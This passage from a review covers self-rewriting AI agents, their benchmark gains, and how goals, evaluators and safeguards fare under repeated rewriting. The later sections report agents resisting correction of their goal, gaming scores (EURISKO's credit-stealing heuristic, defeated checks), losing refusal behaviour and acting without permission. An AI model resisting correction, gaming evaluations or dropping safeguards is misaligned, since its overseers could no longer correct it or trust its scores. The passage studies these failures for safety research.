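Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made this step editable as well. A hyperagent is one program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent changes the program, including its own part of it. At first both parts are very simple. The task agent calls the model once and returns the answer. The meta agent receives the code, the results so far and the number of rounds left, with an instruction to change anything it likes. The system keeps an archive and chooses parents much as the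 Darwin Gödel Machine does. The group ran each experiment five times and reported the median scores on test tasks:

| Task | First agent | Best agent found | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (full Polyglot) | 0.084 | 0.267 | Darwin Gödel Machine: 0.142 to 0.307 |
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0.0 | 0.710 | Existing reviewing agent: 0.630 |
| Designing rewards for a simulated robot | 0.060 | 0.372 | Standard reward: 0.348 |

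In coding, the gain is about as large as the Darwin Gödel Machine's, even without instructions written for coding. The rise from zero in paper review overstates the improvement, because the first agent failed by not giving its answers in the required format, and even an agent that rejected every paper would have scored above zero. The eight-point lead over the existing reviewing agent is more informative. Both scores measure agreement with the conference's decisions, not whether the agent can write a useful review.

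The robot task is a better test of general skill, because the agents practised on a different problem. During the search, they wrote reward functions that trained a four-legged robot to walk forward, but the test required one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. The best hyperagents almost always found rewards that made the robot jump, while agents from a hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often found rewards that only made it stand tall. The hand-adapted machine's median scores were also lower, at 0.590 for paper review and 0.348 for the robot task, but neither difference was statistically significant. Hyperagents may therefore mainly save researchers the work of adapting the instructions for each kind of task.

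Some of the changes affected how the hyperagents searched, adding a memory that lasted from one round to the next and code to track which changes had helped. However, in the main experiments, the hyperagents could not change the evaluation or the rule for choosing parents.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists Gödel Agent as another system that can edit its own procedure for making changes. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that Gödel Agent modifies its code while it runs. It also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which adds to its own tools during a software task rather than between rounds.

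### Keeping a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation

The archives above hold many agents that are worse than their parents. AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, instead keeps one agent and replaces it only with a better one. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for a task, such as training a predictive model. It sees a public score for each attempt and finally submits the solution it considers best. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent.

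The acceptance test uses a private score. The system runs each submitted solution on data that the research agent never sees, and averages the results over all *T* tasks:

*g*(*a*) = (1/*T*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *r*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>private</sup>

A rewrite becomes the current agent only if its grade is higher than every earlier agent's. Finding solutions that fit only the public data doesn't raise an agent's grade. Every agent has the same dollar budget for each task, so it can't improve its grade by spending more.

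In an eight-day run, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs kept two and four rewrites.

Several of the accepted rewrites changed the research agent's search procedure. At first, the agent always worked on the solution with the highest score, so nearly all its attempts descended from a single draft. The final version labels each draft with one of five strategies, such as making cautious changes or rewriting everything. It chooses between strategies mainly with a bandit formula similar to UCT's. Every five steps, it takes the best solution so far and continues it under a different strategy. It gives the model a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full record, which made prompts 7 to 50 times shorter on four other benchmarks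 and left money for more attempts.

One accepted rewrite included a rule meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution that scored well by luck. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on later runs and found that it had never changed a choice. The grade applies to the whole agent, so a useless part can be accepted along with a useful one.

The research agent cannot see the grade, but the outer agent reads the grades of all earlier versions before it proposes the next. Over 99 attempts, the outer loop can therefore still fit the private data or pick a version that scored well by luck. The system sets no minimum margin of improvement for accepting a version, and Srikanth and colleagues warn that one false acceptance could send the rest of the search in the wrong direction.

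The outer agent in this run was the one Weco's staff had built. It ran on a stronger model (Claude Opus 4.7) than the research agents (Gemini 3 Flash), and it stayed the same while it improved them. Srikanth and colleagues tested separately what happens when an improved agent takes over the outer loop.

### Tests in place of proofs

The systems differ most in how much of the loop a rewrite can reach:

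| System | What a rewrite can change | What stays fixed | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver | Language model, utility function | Best score among the proposed versions |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | The agent's whole codebase | Language model, benchmarks | The best-scoring agent becomes the editor |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code, tools and prompts | Language models, o1's instructions, tests, choice of parents | The child can still edit code |
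| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The same | Language model, tests, choice of parents | No minimum score; the clade's results affect who becomes a parent |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | The same | The same, and the three kinds of edit | The same as for Huxley |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code and the code that proposes changes | Language model, tests, choice of parents | No minimum score; results affect who becomes a parent |
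| AIDE² | The research agent, including its search procedure | Language models, outer agent, tasks, budgets | A higher private grade than any earlier agent |
| Darzi and colleagues' method | The system prompt and the solving loop | Language model, prediction formula, tests | A place among the four best scores |

None of these systems proves that its changes are useful, although three are named after the Gödel machine. Zhang and colleagues say such proofs are impossible in practice. They give the example of a new testing tool, which seems like an obvious improvement but may confuse a model that works best with another kind of tool. Whether the tool helps depends on how the model was trained, and a proof would need axioms describing that training, which no one has.

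Their tests also measure less than the target theorem covers, because a benchmark score measures only the agent's current performance, not the benefits of later rewrites. Clade metaproductivity comes closer, but it counts only descendants that already exist. All the systems in the table also rely on a score that rewrites are not supposed to change, although the Red Queen Gödel Machine develops its evaluators together with its agents.

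A careful statistical test would be a more realistic standard than a proof, but it would be expensive. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's experiment, 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. At that price, the 8,100 paired comparisons that a Statistical Gödel Machine might need to confirm a five-point gain would cost about $94,500, over four times as much as the entire run. Even a test that needed fewer comparisons would require tasks that the search has not used, and Polyglot contains only 225 tasks in total.

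## Whether self-reference adds to the gain

The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score from 20% to 50% while rewriting its own code, but the rise alone doesn't show that self-reference helped. An editor that never changed might have produced an equally good agent by trying as many edits. There are three separate claims here, and each needs a different comparison:

| Claim | Comparison that would test it |
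|---|---|
| The system got better at its tasks | The first and last agents attempt tasks that the search never used. The first agent may spend as much compute as the search did, for example on extra attempts |
| The system got better at improving | The original improver and the rewritten one start from the same agent with the same budget. Fresh tasks show which of them produced the better agent |
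| The gains compound | In one run, each new improver takes over the next round. In another, the original improver does all the rounds. The gap between the runs widens |

The two improvers need the same starting agent because a weak agent has more room to improve. An improver that raises a score from 20% to 40% isn't necessarily better than one that raises it from 70% to 75%.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine with parts removed

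The machine's designers also ran two reduced versions. In one, the first agent edits every later agent, so the editor never changes. In the other there is no archive, and the system always edits the latest working agent, whatever its score. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) analyses the public logs, which contain one run of each version on each benchmark. On SWE-bench, all three versions started at about 20%:

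| Version | Highest score in 80 rounds | Average change in score per working edit | Highest score in simulations where edits don't help on average (median and 90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 50% | +1.1 points | 51% (37–65%) |
| Fixed editor | 39% | −0.7 points | 44% (31–59%) |
| No archive | 23% | +0.1 points | 24% (23–27%) |

At face value, the archive mattered more than self-editing. The fixed editor still gained 19 points, while the version without an archive hardly improved.

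In the simulations, the true effect of an edit averages zero, though some edits help and others harm. The best score still rises because the system tends to choose parents that score well. Rong He took the spread of effects, the noise and the share of working agents from the same logs, so a close match with the real scores is not surprising. The match shows that selection could have produced those scores without edits that help on average, but it doesn't establish that this is what happened.

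In the simulations, the ranges of single-run results for the full and fixed-editor versions overlap from 37% to 59%, so one run of each can't establish that self-editing caused the 11-point gap. If every run cost $22,000, as the original did, five runs of each version would cost $220,000.

Self-editing had a clearer effect on how many edits produced a working agent. On SWE-bench, 49% did when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the first agent did all the editing. Between the first and second halves of each run, the share rose from 43% to 55% with self-editing and fell from 42% to 23% with the first agent as editor. On Polyglot, the overall shares were 75% with self-editing and 23% without it. The first agent may have had more trouble with later agents because their code had become less like its own.

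But Rong He found no sign that better agents made better edits. The average change in score fell by 2.1 points for every ten generations. A higher share of working agents provides more candidates to select from, but this advantage is limited because the share started at 43% and can grow by a factor of at most 2.3.

### Whether edits fix the failures that prompted them

A system that has become good at improving itself should be able to learn from its failures. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives the model o1 the log of one task that the parent agent failed, usually chosen at random. If the log helps o1 find the cause of the failure, the child agent should solve that task more often than the other tasks its parent failed. Those other tasks are a fair comparison because the choice is random.

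Rong He could check for 145 edits whether an edit prompted by a failed task helped the child solve that task. The child solved it in 12 cases (8.3%), when about 16 would have been likely if the choice of task made no difference. The success rate on the parent's other failures was 11.6%. The difference of −3.3 points has a 95% confidence interval from −8.2 to +2.0, so a large benefit from seeing the failure is unlikely. The test had an 89% chance of detecting an eight-point benefit, according to a reference calculation. In one run, o1 responded to three different failures by proposing the same change, letting the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files.

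That was still a sensible change. The instructions ask o1 for a general improvement, and an edit that removes a cause shared by every failure would help with all of them equally, so the test can't show that the edits were useless. But on average they achieved little. A typical edit in the full SWE-bench run fixed about seven of the 58 tasks and broke about six. Across the three SWE-bench runs, edits based on o1's diagnosis of a failure raised the score by an average of 0.33 points, and edits with a goal the designers wrote in advance raised it by 0.34.

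Feedback had more effect in experiments where the editor saw the failed question together with the correct answer. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, revised the written instructions it used to answer 180 questions. It started either from sound instructions or from the same instructions with three wrong rules added, such as one to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten:

| Starting instructions | Repaired the failure shown | Repaired other failures | Average change in total score |
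|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 52% | 27% | −19.0 points |
| With wrong rules | 61% | 24% | +5.4 points |

The revisions of the sound instructions often fixed the question the model had studied, but they broke 31% of the answers that had been right. Many of these revisions dropped the line that told the model to keep its reasoning short and specified how to write its answer. In a second study, the editor couldn't change that line, and revisions of sound instructions lowered the score on new questions by at most one point on average. Qwen3-4B did 20 points better at repairing a failure when it saw that failure again than when it saw a similar one. For Phi-4-mini, another small model, the advantage was seven points and not statistically significant.

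### Carrying an improvement method to a new task

Hyperagents allow a more direct test of whether a system gets better at improving, because they can rewrite the code that proposes changes. Their developers took hyperagents that had practised on paper review and robot rewards, and tested them on an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. According to The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*, the practised hyperagents gained 0.630 in 50 rounds, while new hyperagents and agents from the original Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing. The difference was statistically significant.

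This is the best evidence so far that a self-rewriting agent can learn a method of improvement that works on tasks it didn't practise on. The memory and tracking code that hyperagents build for themselves would be useful for almost any task. But the test covers only one new task, grading mathematics, which resembles paper review because both require judging someone else's work. Agents given the same number of rounds may also use different amounts of compute, since one that keeps a memory and analyses its results may call the language model more often.

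New hyperagents are also a weak control, because their code for proposing changes is deliberately crude. The agents improved little or not at all when the group kept this code fixed. That shows the crude code was poor at improving agents, but it doesn't show that good code would have to rewrite itself. Hyperagents did not clearly outperform the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses instructions written by people to propose changes.

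Results were similar in early experiments where hyperagents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents. They found ways to balance proven agents against new ones. According to The Decoder, their rules beat random choice but not carefully hand-designed rules. Self-reference has therefore helped a crude improver catch up with human designs, but it hasn't clearly taken an improver past them.

### Paying for the search

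A self-improving system can also look better than its rivals because it has used more compute. Darzi and colleagues avoided this by giving every method the same number of checks, where a check is one run of an agent on one task. Each method got 9,280 checks on Polyglot and 8,496 on HumanEval+, a set of Python exercises. Their own method used 6,144 of these on its 96 trial edits. After those and some related tests, it had enough checks left for only 24 more edits, while Huxley-style selection could run 144 on Polyglot and 176 on HumanEval+.

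The average scores on 100 HumanEval+ tasks that the search hadn't used were:

| Method | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 81.2% | 82.3% |
| Best of the 96 trial edits | 82.8% | 85.1% |
| Search guided only by the parents' scores | 84.2% | 85.3% |
| Huxley-style selection | 85.1% | 86.5% |
| Search guided by predictions about each edit | 87.0% | 86.6% |

With GPT-4o, adding predictions about each edit to a search that had used only the parents' scores raised its result by 2.8 points (95% interval 0.7 to 5.0). The search with predictions also scored 1.9 points higher than Huxley-style selection, but that difference could be due to chance, because its interval runs from −0.9 to 4.7.

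The best trial edit is a useful control for testing whether long chains of rewriting help, because every trial agent is at most two edits from the starting agent. With Claude, the best trial edit gains 2.8 points and the full method gains 4.3, and the remaining 1.5 points could be due to chance. With GPT-4o, the gains are 1.6 and 5.8 points, so continuing the search seems to have helped more. The comparison slightly favours the longer search because it runs more checks in addition to those used on the trial edits.

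Methods with the same number of checks can still use different amounts of computation, because the budget doesn't count the model calls for writing edits. The prediction method writes nearly 300 possible edits in a whole search, including the trial edits. The starting agent uses none of the budget. If it could use 8,496 extra runs for further attempts at difficult tasks, it might close part of the gap without any rewriting. As with a learned optimiser, the search is worth the computation only if people use the result often enough.

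### When gains compound

Suppose the first round of self-improvement gains 10 points on a scale with no upper limit, and each later round gains *r* times as much as the one before. After *n* rounds, the total gain is

10 + 10*r* + 10*r*² + … + 10*r*<sup>*n*−1</sup> = 10·(1 − *r<sup>n</sup>*)/(1 − *r*), if *r* is not 1

The total approaches 20 with *r* = 0.5 and 100 with *r* = 0.9. At *r* = 1, every round adds another 10 points, so the total grows without limit. Above 1, each round adds more than the last.

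Self-reference can be valuable even if *r* stays below 1. Raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the eventual total only from 20 to 25, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 100 to 200. Rising compute requirements can cancel this advantage. If each round takes twice as much compute as the last but yields the same gain, the improvement per unit of compute halves each round.

Estimating *r* takes many rounds. After three rounds, the total is 27.1 points for *r* = 0.9 and 33.1 for *r* = 1.1. The six-point gap is smaller than the typical random error of a single score on 60 tasks. After 20 rounds the totals would be 88 and 573, but *r* may change by then. It can fall as easy improvements run out, or rise if a new tool makes further ones easier to find.

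*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a similar quantity for AI research, the recursive reproduction number, which compares how strongly each improvement helps produce the next with how quickly further progress gets harder. In the paper's simplest model, more productive research speeds up progress without changing whether the gains compound. Rapid progress is therefore not evidence of compounding, and compounding can begin before anyone notices an acceleration.

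Few experiments have run long enough to test whether self-reference adds to the gain. In tests with several rounds of transfer, practised hyperagents still had a higher median score than new ones, but the difference was no longer significant. In Rong He's second study, Qwen3-4B revised its instructions eight times in succession. Starting from instructions with one wrong rule, two versions of this loop gained 14.5 and 13.3 points on new questions, and an existing prompt optimiser with a matched budget gained 14.4. All three gained by removing the wrong rule. None improved on average when starting from sound instructions. The loops never rewrote the procedure for revising instructions, so they don't test self-reference, but they show how a repeated search can stop gaining once it has fixed the main fault.

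*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen et al., 2026), a survey that has not been peer-reviewed, concludes that some systems have got better at producing later updates in limited settings, but that reliably accelerating self-improvement has not been established.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is such a loop in commercial use. Google's Gemini models propose changes to programs, and automatic tests score the results. One result was a faster kernel, a piece of low-level code for a common calculation, which cut the time needed to train Gemini, the model family AlphaEvolve itself runs on, by about 1%.

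A 1% saving in training time is useful at Google's scale but adds little to the loop. It would take 69 successive cuts of 1% to halve the training time. If each cut were 0.9 times the size of the one before, all of them together would save only about 10%. A faster kernel also doesn't make Gemini better at finding kernels. For that, Google would have to spend the saved compute on a stronger model, and the stronger model would have to find a saving that the previous model had missed.

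### Acceleration in AI research

Economists have studied the same feedback for the whole process of AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress could keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. Their basic condition is

ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *C*)·ε(*C*, *A*) > 1

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as training needs less compute to reach a given level of ability. *Ȧ* is the rate at which *A* improves, and *C* is the capability of AI models. Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which the first quantity changes when the second rises by 1%. The first term measures how past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The product describes the loop in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which speed up the search for better algorithms.

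If the first term were 0.4 and the two elasticities in the loop were 0.8 and 0.5, the sum would be 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8. Progress would continue, but at a falling percentage rate. A sum of 1 gives a constant rate, as *r* = 1 does when rounds take equal time and gains are percentages.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback loop from better AI to faster AI research can sustain an acceleration if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, makes that research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. The loop therefore seems too weak, but they see evidence that it is getting stronger. Shortages of computing power, data or human judgement could weaken it again.

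METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and employs Cunningham, examined progress at Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but it considered this share very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

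The estimate also depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) gives a range from 1.1 to 2.9, and a figure of 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't easily check which analysis is best. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

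The scores come largely from tasks with answers that a computer can check. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that developers train models on this kind of task, so the scores can rise faster than the other abilities that research needs. This is a good reason not to treat a doubling on benchmarks as a doubling of all research progress. However, much AI research consists of writing code, which a computer can check.

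Even an exact figure would not measure the gain from a search procedure that rewrites itself. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly used AI as an assistant, and people still direct the work. The company can also hire staff or buy chips while its models improve. There is no control, such as an otherwise identical company that kept using Anthropic's models from October 2025, to show how much the newer models added.

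## Goals, evaluators and safeguards under repeated rewriting

Repeated rewriting can change a system's goal, the code that scores later rewrites, or a check that prevents harmful actions, as well as the system's skill at its task. A rising score may not reveal these changes.

### Why a self-modifying agent might keep its goal

A Gödel machine can rewrite its own utility function, but Schmidhuber's design allows this only if the machine can prove that the new function is better according to the old one. A few changes could pass this test, such as replacing a slow formula with a faster one that ranks all outcomes in the same way. A change of goal would usually fail, because it leads to behaviour that the old function rates lower.

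This rule protects a wrong goal as firmly as a right one. If the route planner that counts kilometres instead of punctual deliveries were a Gödel machine, it would reject a rewrite that made punctuality its goal, because the routes would get longer. A proof that the owner prefers punctuality wouldn't change this, because the target theorem doesn't include the owner's preferences.

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions pursue them too. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives a formal version of this argument, in which an agent that modifies itself only if this strictly raises its expected utility won't change its utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves a stronger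 result and shows that it depends on how the agent calculates value.

In their model, the agent chooses two things at every step: an action in the world, and the policy or utility function it will use from the next step on. It can make any modification at any time. Each step has a utility *u* between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, which is less than 1, reduces the weight of later steps:

*V* = E[*u*<sub>1</sub> + γ*u*<sub>2</sub> + γ²*u*<sub>3</sub> + …]

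The total is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ). Everitt and colleagues compare three agents that fill in this formula differently:

| Agent | Utility function used to judge a future step | Policy the agent expects to follow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Its present one | It adopts a utility function that rates everything as perfect |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | It is indifferent to modifications and may damage itself by accident |
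| Realistic | Its present one | The one it is about to adopt | It makes only harmless modifications |

Their example is a chess program that discovers it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. To add some numbers, suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the program's play earns 0.6 per step, for a discounted total of 6. If it stopped trying to win, its play would earn only 0.1 per step under the original utility function.

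The hedonistic program calculates a utility of 1 per step after the change, a total of 10, so it makes the change. The ignorant program predicts that it will play as before whether or not it makes the change, so it calculates 6 for both options and might choose either. The realistic program predicts that it would play badly from the next step on if it made the change. Its present utility function gives the change a value of 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5, compared with 6 for playing as before, so it keeps its goal.

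Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will always act optimally according to its original utility function. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers a policy that would make a worse choice after some observation. It assigns every possible observation a probability above zero, so adopting that policy would lower its expected total utility. An optimal agent therefore won't adopt it, and the same argument applies at each later step.

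The theorem assumes an agent that makes no mistakes and knows what every modification will do. Such an agent calculates the value of a later policy directly, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. The theorem also assumes that the utility function doesn't reward or punish modifications themselves. A realistic chess program might still tamper with the board software so that it reports wins, because this changes the program's inputs and not its goal. The theorem applies to the utility function the agent actually uses, which in a mesa-optimiser may differ from the one its designers trained it on.

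Everitt and colleagues list drawbacks of an agent that firmly preserves its goal. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant it to learn the right goal over time, it may modify itself to stop learning, because it judges any later change of goal as a loss by its present one. It may also stop exploring if exploration lowers its expected utility.

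### How small errors of judgement can grow

Real agents make mistakes. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) used the same model to study slightly imperfect agents in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*. One kind is the ε-optimiser, whose choices are worth at most ε less than the best choice in total discounted utility.

An ε-optimiser that cannot modify itself makes every decision with the same nearly optimal policy, so its loss never exceeds ε. If it can modify itself, an early choice can install a much worse policy for later. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the highest possible total discounted reward is 100. An agent might adopt a policy that works well for 1,000 steps and then earns nothing. This failure reduces the total, as measured from the start, by at most 0.99<sup>1,000</sup> × 100, or about 0.004. An agent with an ε of 0.01 can therefore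 adopt the policy, even though after 1,000 steps it will lose all the reward it could still have earned.

The same reasoning gives the general bound. A loss of δ at step *t* counts as γ<sup>*t*−1</sup>δ at the start, and this can't exceed ε. So δ is at most ε/γ<sup>*t*−1</sup>, which grows exponentially with *t* until it reaches the highest possible total.

Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that always choose the best action by their own lights but have a slightly wrong utility function, wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor. Here are three of the bounds, with figures for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01:

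| Imperfection | Bound on the loss | Loss out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices up to ε worse than the best | min(ε/γ<sup>*t*−1</sup>, 1/(1 − γ)) | 0.01 at the start, 1.5 after 500 steps, 100 after 917 |
| Utility per step wrong by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 2 at any time |
| Probabilities wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 99.5 at any time |

The last two bounds don't grow with time, and an agent's ability to modify itself doesn't make them worse. An agent with slightly wrong beliefs still chooses successors that are best by those beliefs. But the loss can be large from the beginning. In the table, an agent whose beliefs are off by one percentage point could lose nearly everything, although this bound may be up to twice the true worst case.

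These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly. They assume that the agent can modify itself without limit, that it discounts the future exponentially, and that nobody corrects it. An agent with random errors might make some good modifications by chance as well as bad ones. The growth comes entirely from discounting. In a finite life without discounting, the same argument would keep the later loss within ε, but Tětek and colleagues leave that case for future work.

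The two sets of results conflict in practice. An agent whose judgement may get worse needs someone to check and correct it from time to time, but a realistic agent resists having its goal corrected.

### Evaluators that a rewrite can reach

A system can also keep its stated goal while its measure of success becomes worthless. Douglas Lenat encountered this around 1980 with EURISKO, a program that invented new heuristics and gave each a numerical rating of its worth. One new heuristic's rating quickly rose almost to the maximum. Lenat couldn't see why until he watched it closely and found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery.

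One heuristic in EURISKO gained credit without discovering anything. Lenat found this kind of failure hard to prevent, because the heuristics could edit the program's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually moved a small part of the code to a protected level that the rest of the program couldn't change.

Some recent agents that rewrite their own code have raised their scores by defeating a check instead of getting better at the task, and a statistical error budget doesn't prevent this.

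Most designers therefore keep the evaluator out of the agent's reach. But a fixed evaluator may be too easy for later agents, or have a bias that they learn to exploit. Some tasks have no good evaluator. For example, there are collections of papers that people have accepted or rejected, but no benchmark can grade a newly written paper.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let the evaluators change under controlled conditions. They first released the design in June 2026 and later revised it. Its archive contains programs that each include agents for the task, evaluators and a meta-agent that edits them all. The search runs in stretches called epochs:

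1. Within an epoch, one frozen evaluator grades the work of every agent.
2. Meanwhile, the system tests challengers to this evaluator on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as real papers with the decisions that people made on them. This set is called the anchor.
3. At the end of the epoch, the evaluator with the best result on the anchor takes over. In a tie, the old one stays.
4. If the evaluator changes, the system erases every score that depended on the old one. It keeps other scores, such as results from executable tests, and regrades old work only when the search returns to it.

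The comparison in the third step uses a cautious estimate of each evaluator's accuracy, such as the 5th percentile of a Beta distribution. A challenger that judged nine out of ten examples correctly gets an estimate of about 64%. A current evaluator that judged 160 out of 200 correctly gets about 75%, so it is kept even though it judged a smaller share of its examples correctly. If every estimate is within η of the evaluator's true accuracy on the anchor, a promotion can lower that accuracy by at most 2η.

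Iacob and colleagues compared this with a search that chose parents by the Huxley method and kept its evaluators fixed. In coding, the tests already provided a reliable score, and the changing evaluator was an additional code reviewer. The best agents from the search with the changing evaluator solved 82.1% of unseen DeepSWE tasks, compared with 75.0% for the fixed search. On Polyglot, the scores were 71.7% and 69.9%. The two searches had similar results on DeepSWE after using the same number of tokens, but the fixed search then stopped improving.

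In paper writing, a panel of four automated reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers from the changing system and 21.8% of those from the fixed one, with about the same resources spent on search. One of the reviewers came from the changing system. Without that reviewer, the average acceptance rates are 42% and 26%, so most of the advantage remains, but no human judged the papers.

The choice of judges mattered more in a test on Olympiad proofs. The changing system's best prover scored 4.33 out of 7, compared with 3.73 for the fixed system and 4.07 for a human-designed prover. When Iacob and colleagues removed their own grader from the panel, the scores were 4.03, 3.60 and 4.08, so the changing system no longer led the human-designed prover.

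The anchor prevents evaluators and agents from becoming more generous to each other, because a reviewer can't get promoted by praising the system's own papers. But a reviewer can judge human-written papers accurately and still be too lenient with papers written to please it. The reviewer in the fixed search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones.

To correct this, the system collected AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer, since replaced, had accepted, and it rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted roughly 30% of AI-written papers and of human papers. It also became stricter on human papers, half of which had actually been accepted in that dataset, and lost some overall accuracy. The method rewards rejecting every collected paper, including any that deserved to be accepted.

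The Red Queen Gödel Machine keeps the anchor, the data splits and the comparison code fixed. Like EURISKO, it therefore still depends on a protected part, but that part evaluates the evaluators and does not have to grade every piece of work.

### Safety behaviour that the score leaves out

An agent can lose a safeguard even if no rewrite is meant to remove it. For example, developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but a coding benchmark contains hardly any such requests. A change that makes the model refuse them less often would then not affect the score.

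*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured such losses in agents that changed their model, memory, tools or way of organising work. In one experiment, where only the memory could change, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. With these notes in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, compared with 99.4% without them. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

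The model's parameters had not changed, so removing the notes should restore its earlier behaviour. The notes filled the prompt with coding advice, which might by itself make the model more inclined to write whatever code the user asks for. Whatever the cause, a routine change meant to improve the agent's coding made it less safe.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from its memory about what people want. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which past actions had earned good feedback, then tested whether the agent would repeat those actions where they would do harm. A customer service agent whose refunds had pleased people began to offer refunds nobody had asked for. In a medical case, an agent told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made this kind of mistake in more than 60% of cases. The researchers invented these histories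 to test the weakness, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often agents make such mistakes in use.

Safety was harder to restore when the model's parameters had changed. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained on tasks they generated themselves, and all of them became less safe. In one run, safety declined gradually throughout 200 training steps. An agent that operated a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. Agents that could make or collect their own tools created and reused tools with possible security flaws in over 76% of cases, and failed to reject malicious tools from outside nearly 93% of the time.

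### Failures that persist after the system detects them

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied what happens after a safeguard fails. Language models edited program code but stayed fixed themselves. Each history of edits began with a correct program that checked permission before every protected action, and the models tried to make it use fewer resources. The study recorded separately whether a program acted without permission and whether it completed its permitted work, so a program that refused everything would also fail.

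A program can save money by remembering a permission and checking it again only when the permission's version number changes. This is safe as long as every withdrawal of permission changes the number. After four generations, Zhang and colleagues introduced permissions that depended on other permissions. Withdrawing one of those other permissions didn't change the dependent permission's version number, so programs that relied on the version number kept acting without valid permission. The founder, which checked every time, remained correct.

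There were 72 histories, divided equally between three editors. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 of the 24 programs became unsafe. Those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to miss permitted work instead, and those from Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. All the programs had passed every test before the change. Zhang and colleagues then continued each history under four rules, which differed in whether a program had to pass the new tests before the editor worked on it and before the system ran it:

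| Program given to the editor | Program the system runs | Unsafe at the end, main tests | Unsafe at the end, new combinations of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by old results | Chosen by old results | 22 | 23 |
| Must pass current tests | Chosen by old results | 22 | 23 |
| Chosen by old results | Must pass current tests | 0 | 2 |
| Must pass current tests | Must pass current tests | 0 | 0 |

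Checking only the program to be edited had no effect on what the system ran. This matters for agents with archives because archives store old scores. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues used parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and of OpenEvolve, an open-source program for evolving code. When the system ranked programs by their old scores, it kept the same unsafe programs through 100 rounds of editing in 22 of 48 histories, even though each of those archives contained a correct alternative.

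Rescoring the archive with the current tests solved most of the problem. After 60 rounds, no history had a program that was unsafe on the main tests, and three had one that was unsafe on new combinations of events. With the old scores, 22 and 25 histories did.

A system can also detect a failure, reject every proposed repair and go on running the faulty program, because many search methods keep the current version when no candidate passes. In 14 cases, the current program and both new proposals failed the tests. Keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, while returning to the founder made all of them safe.

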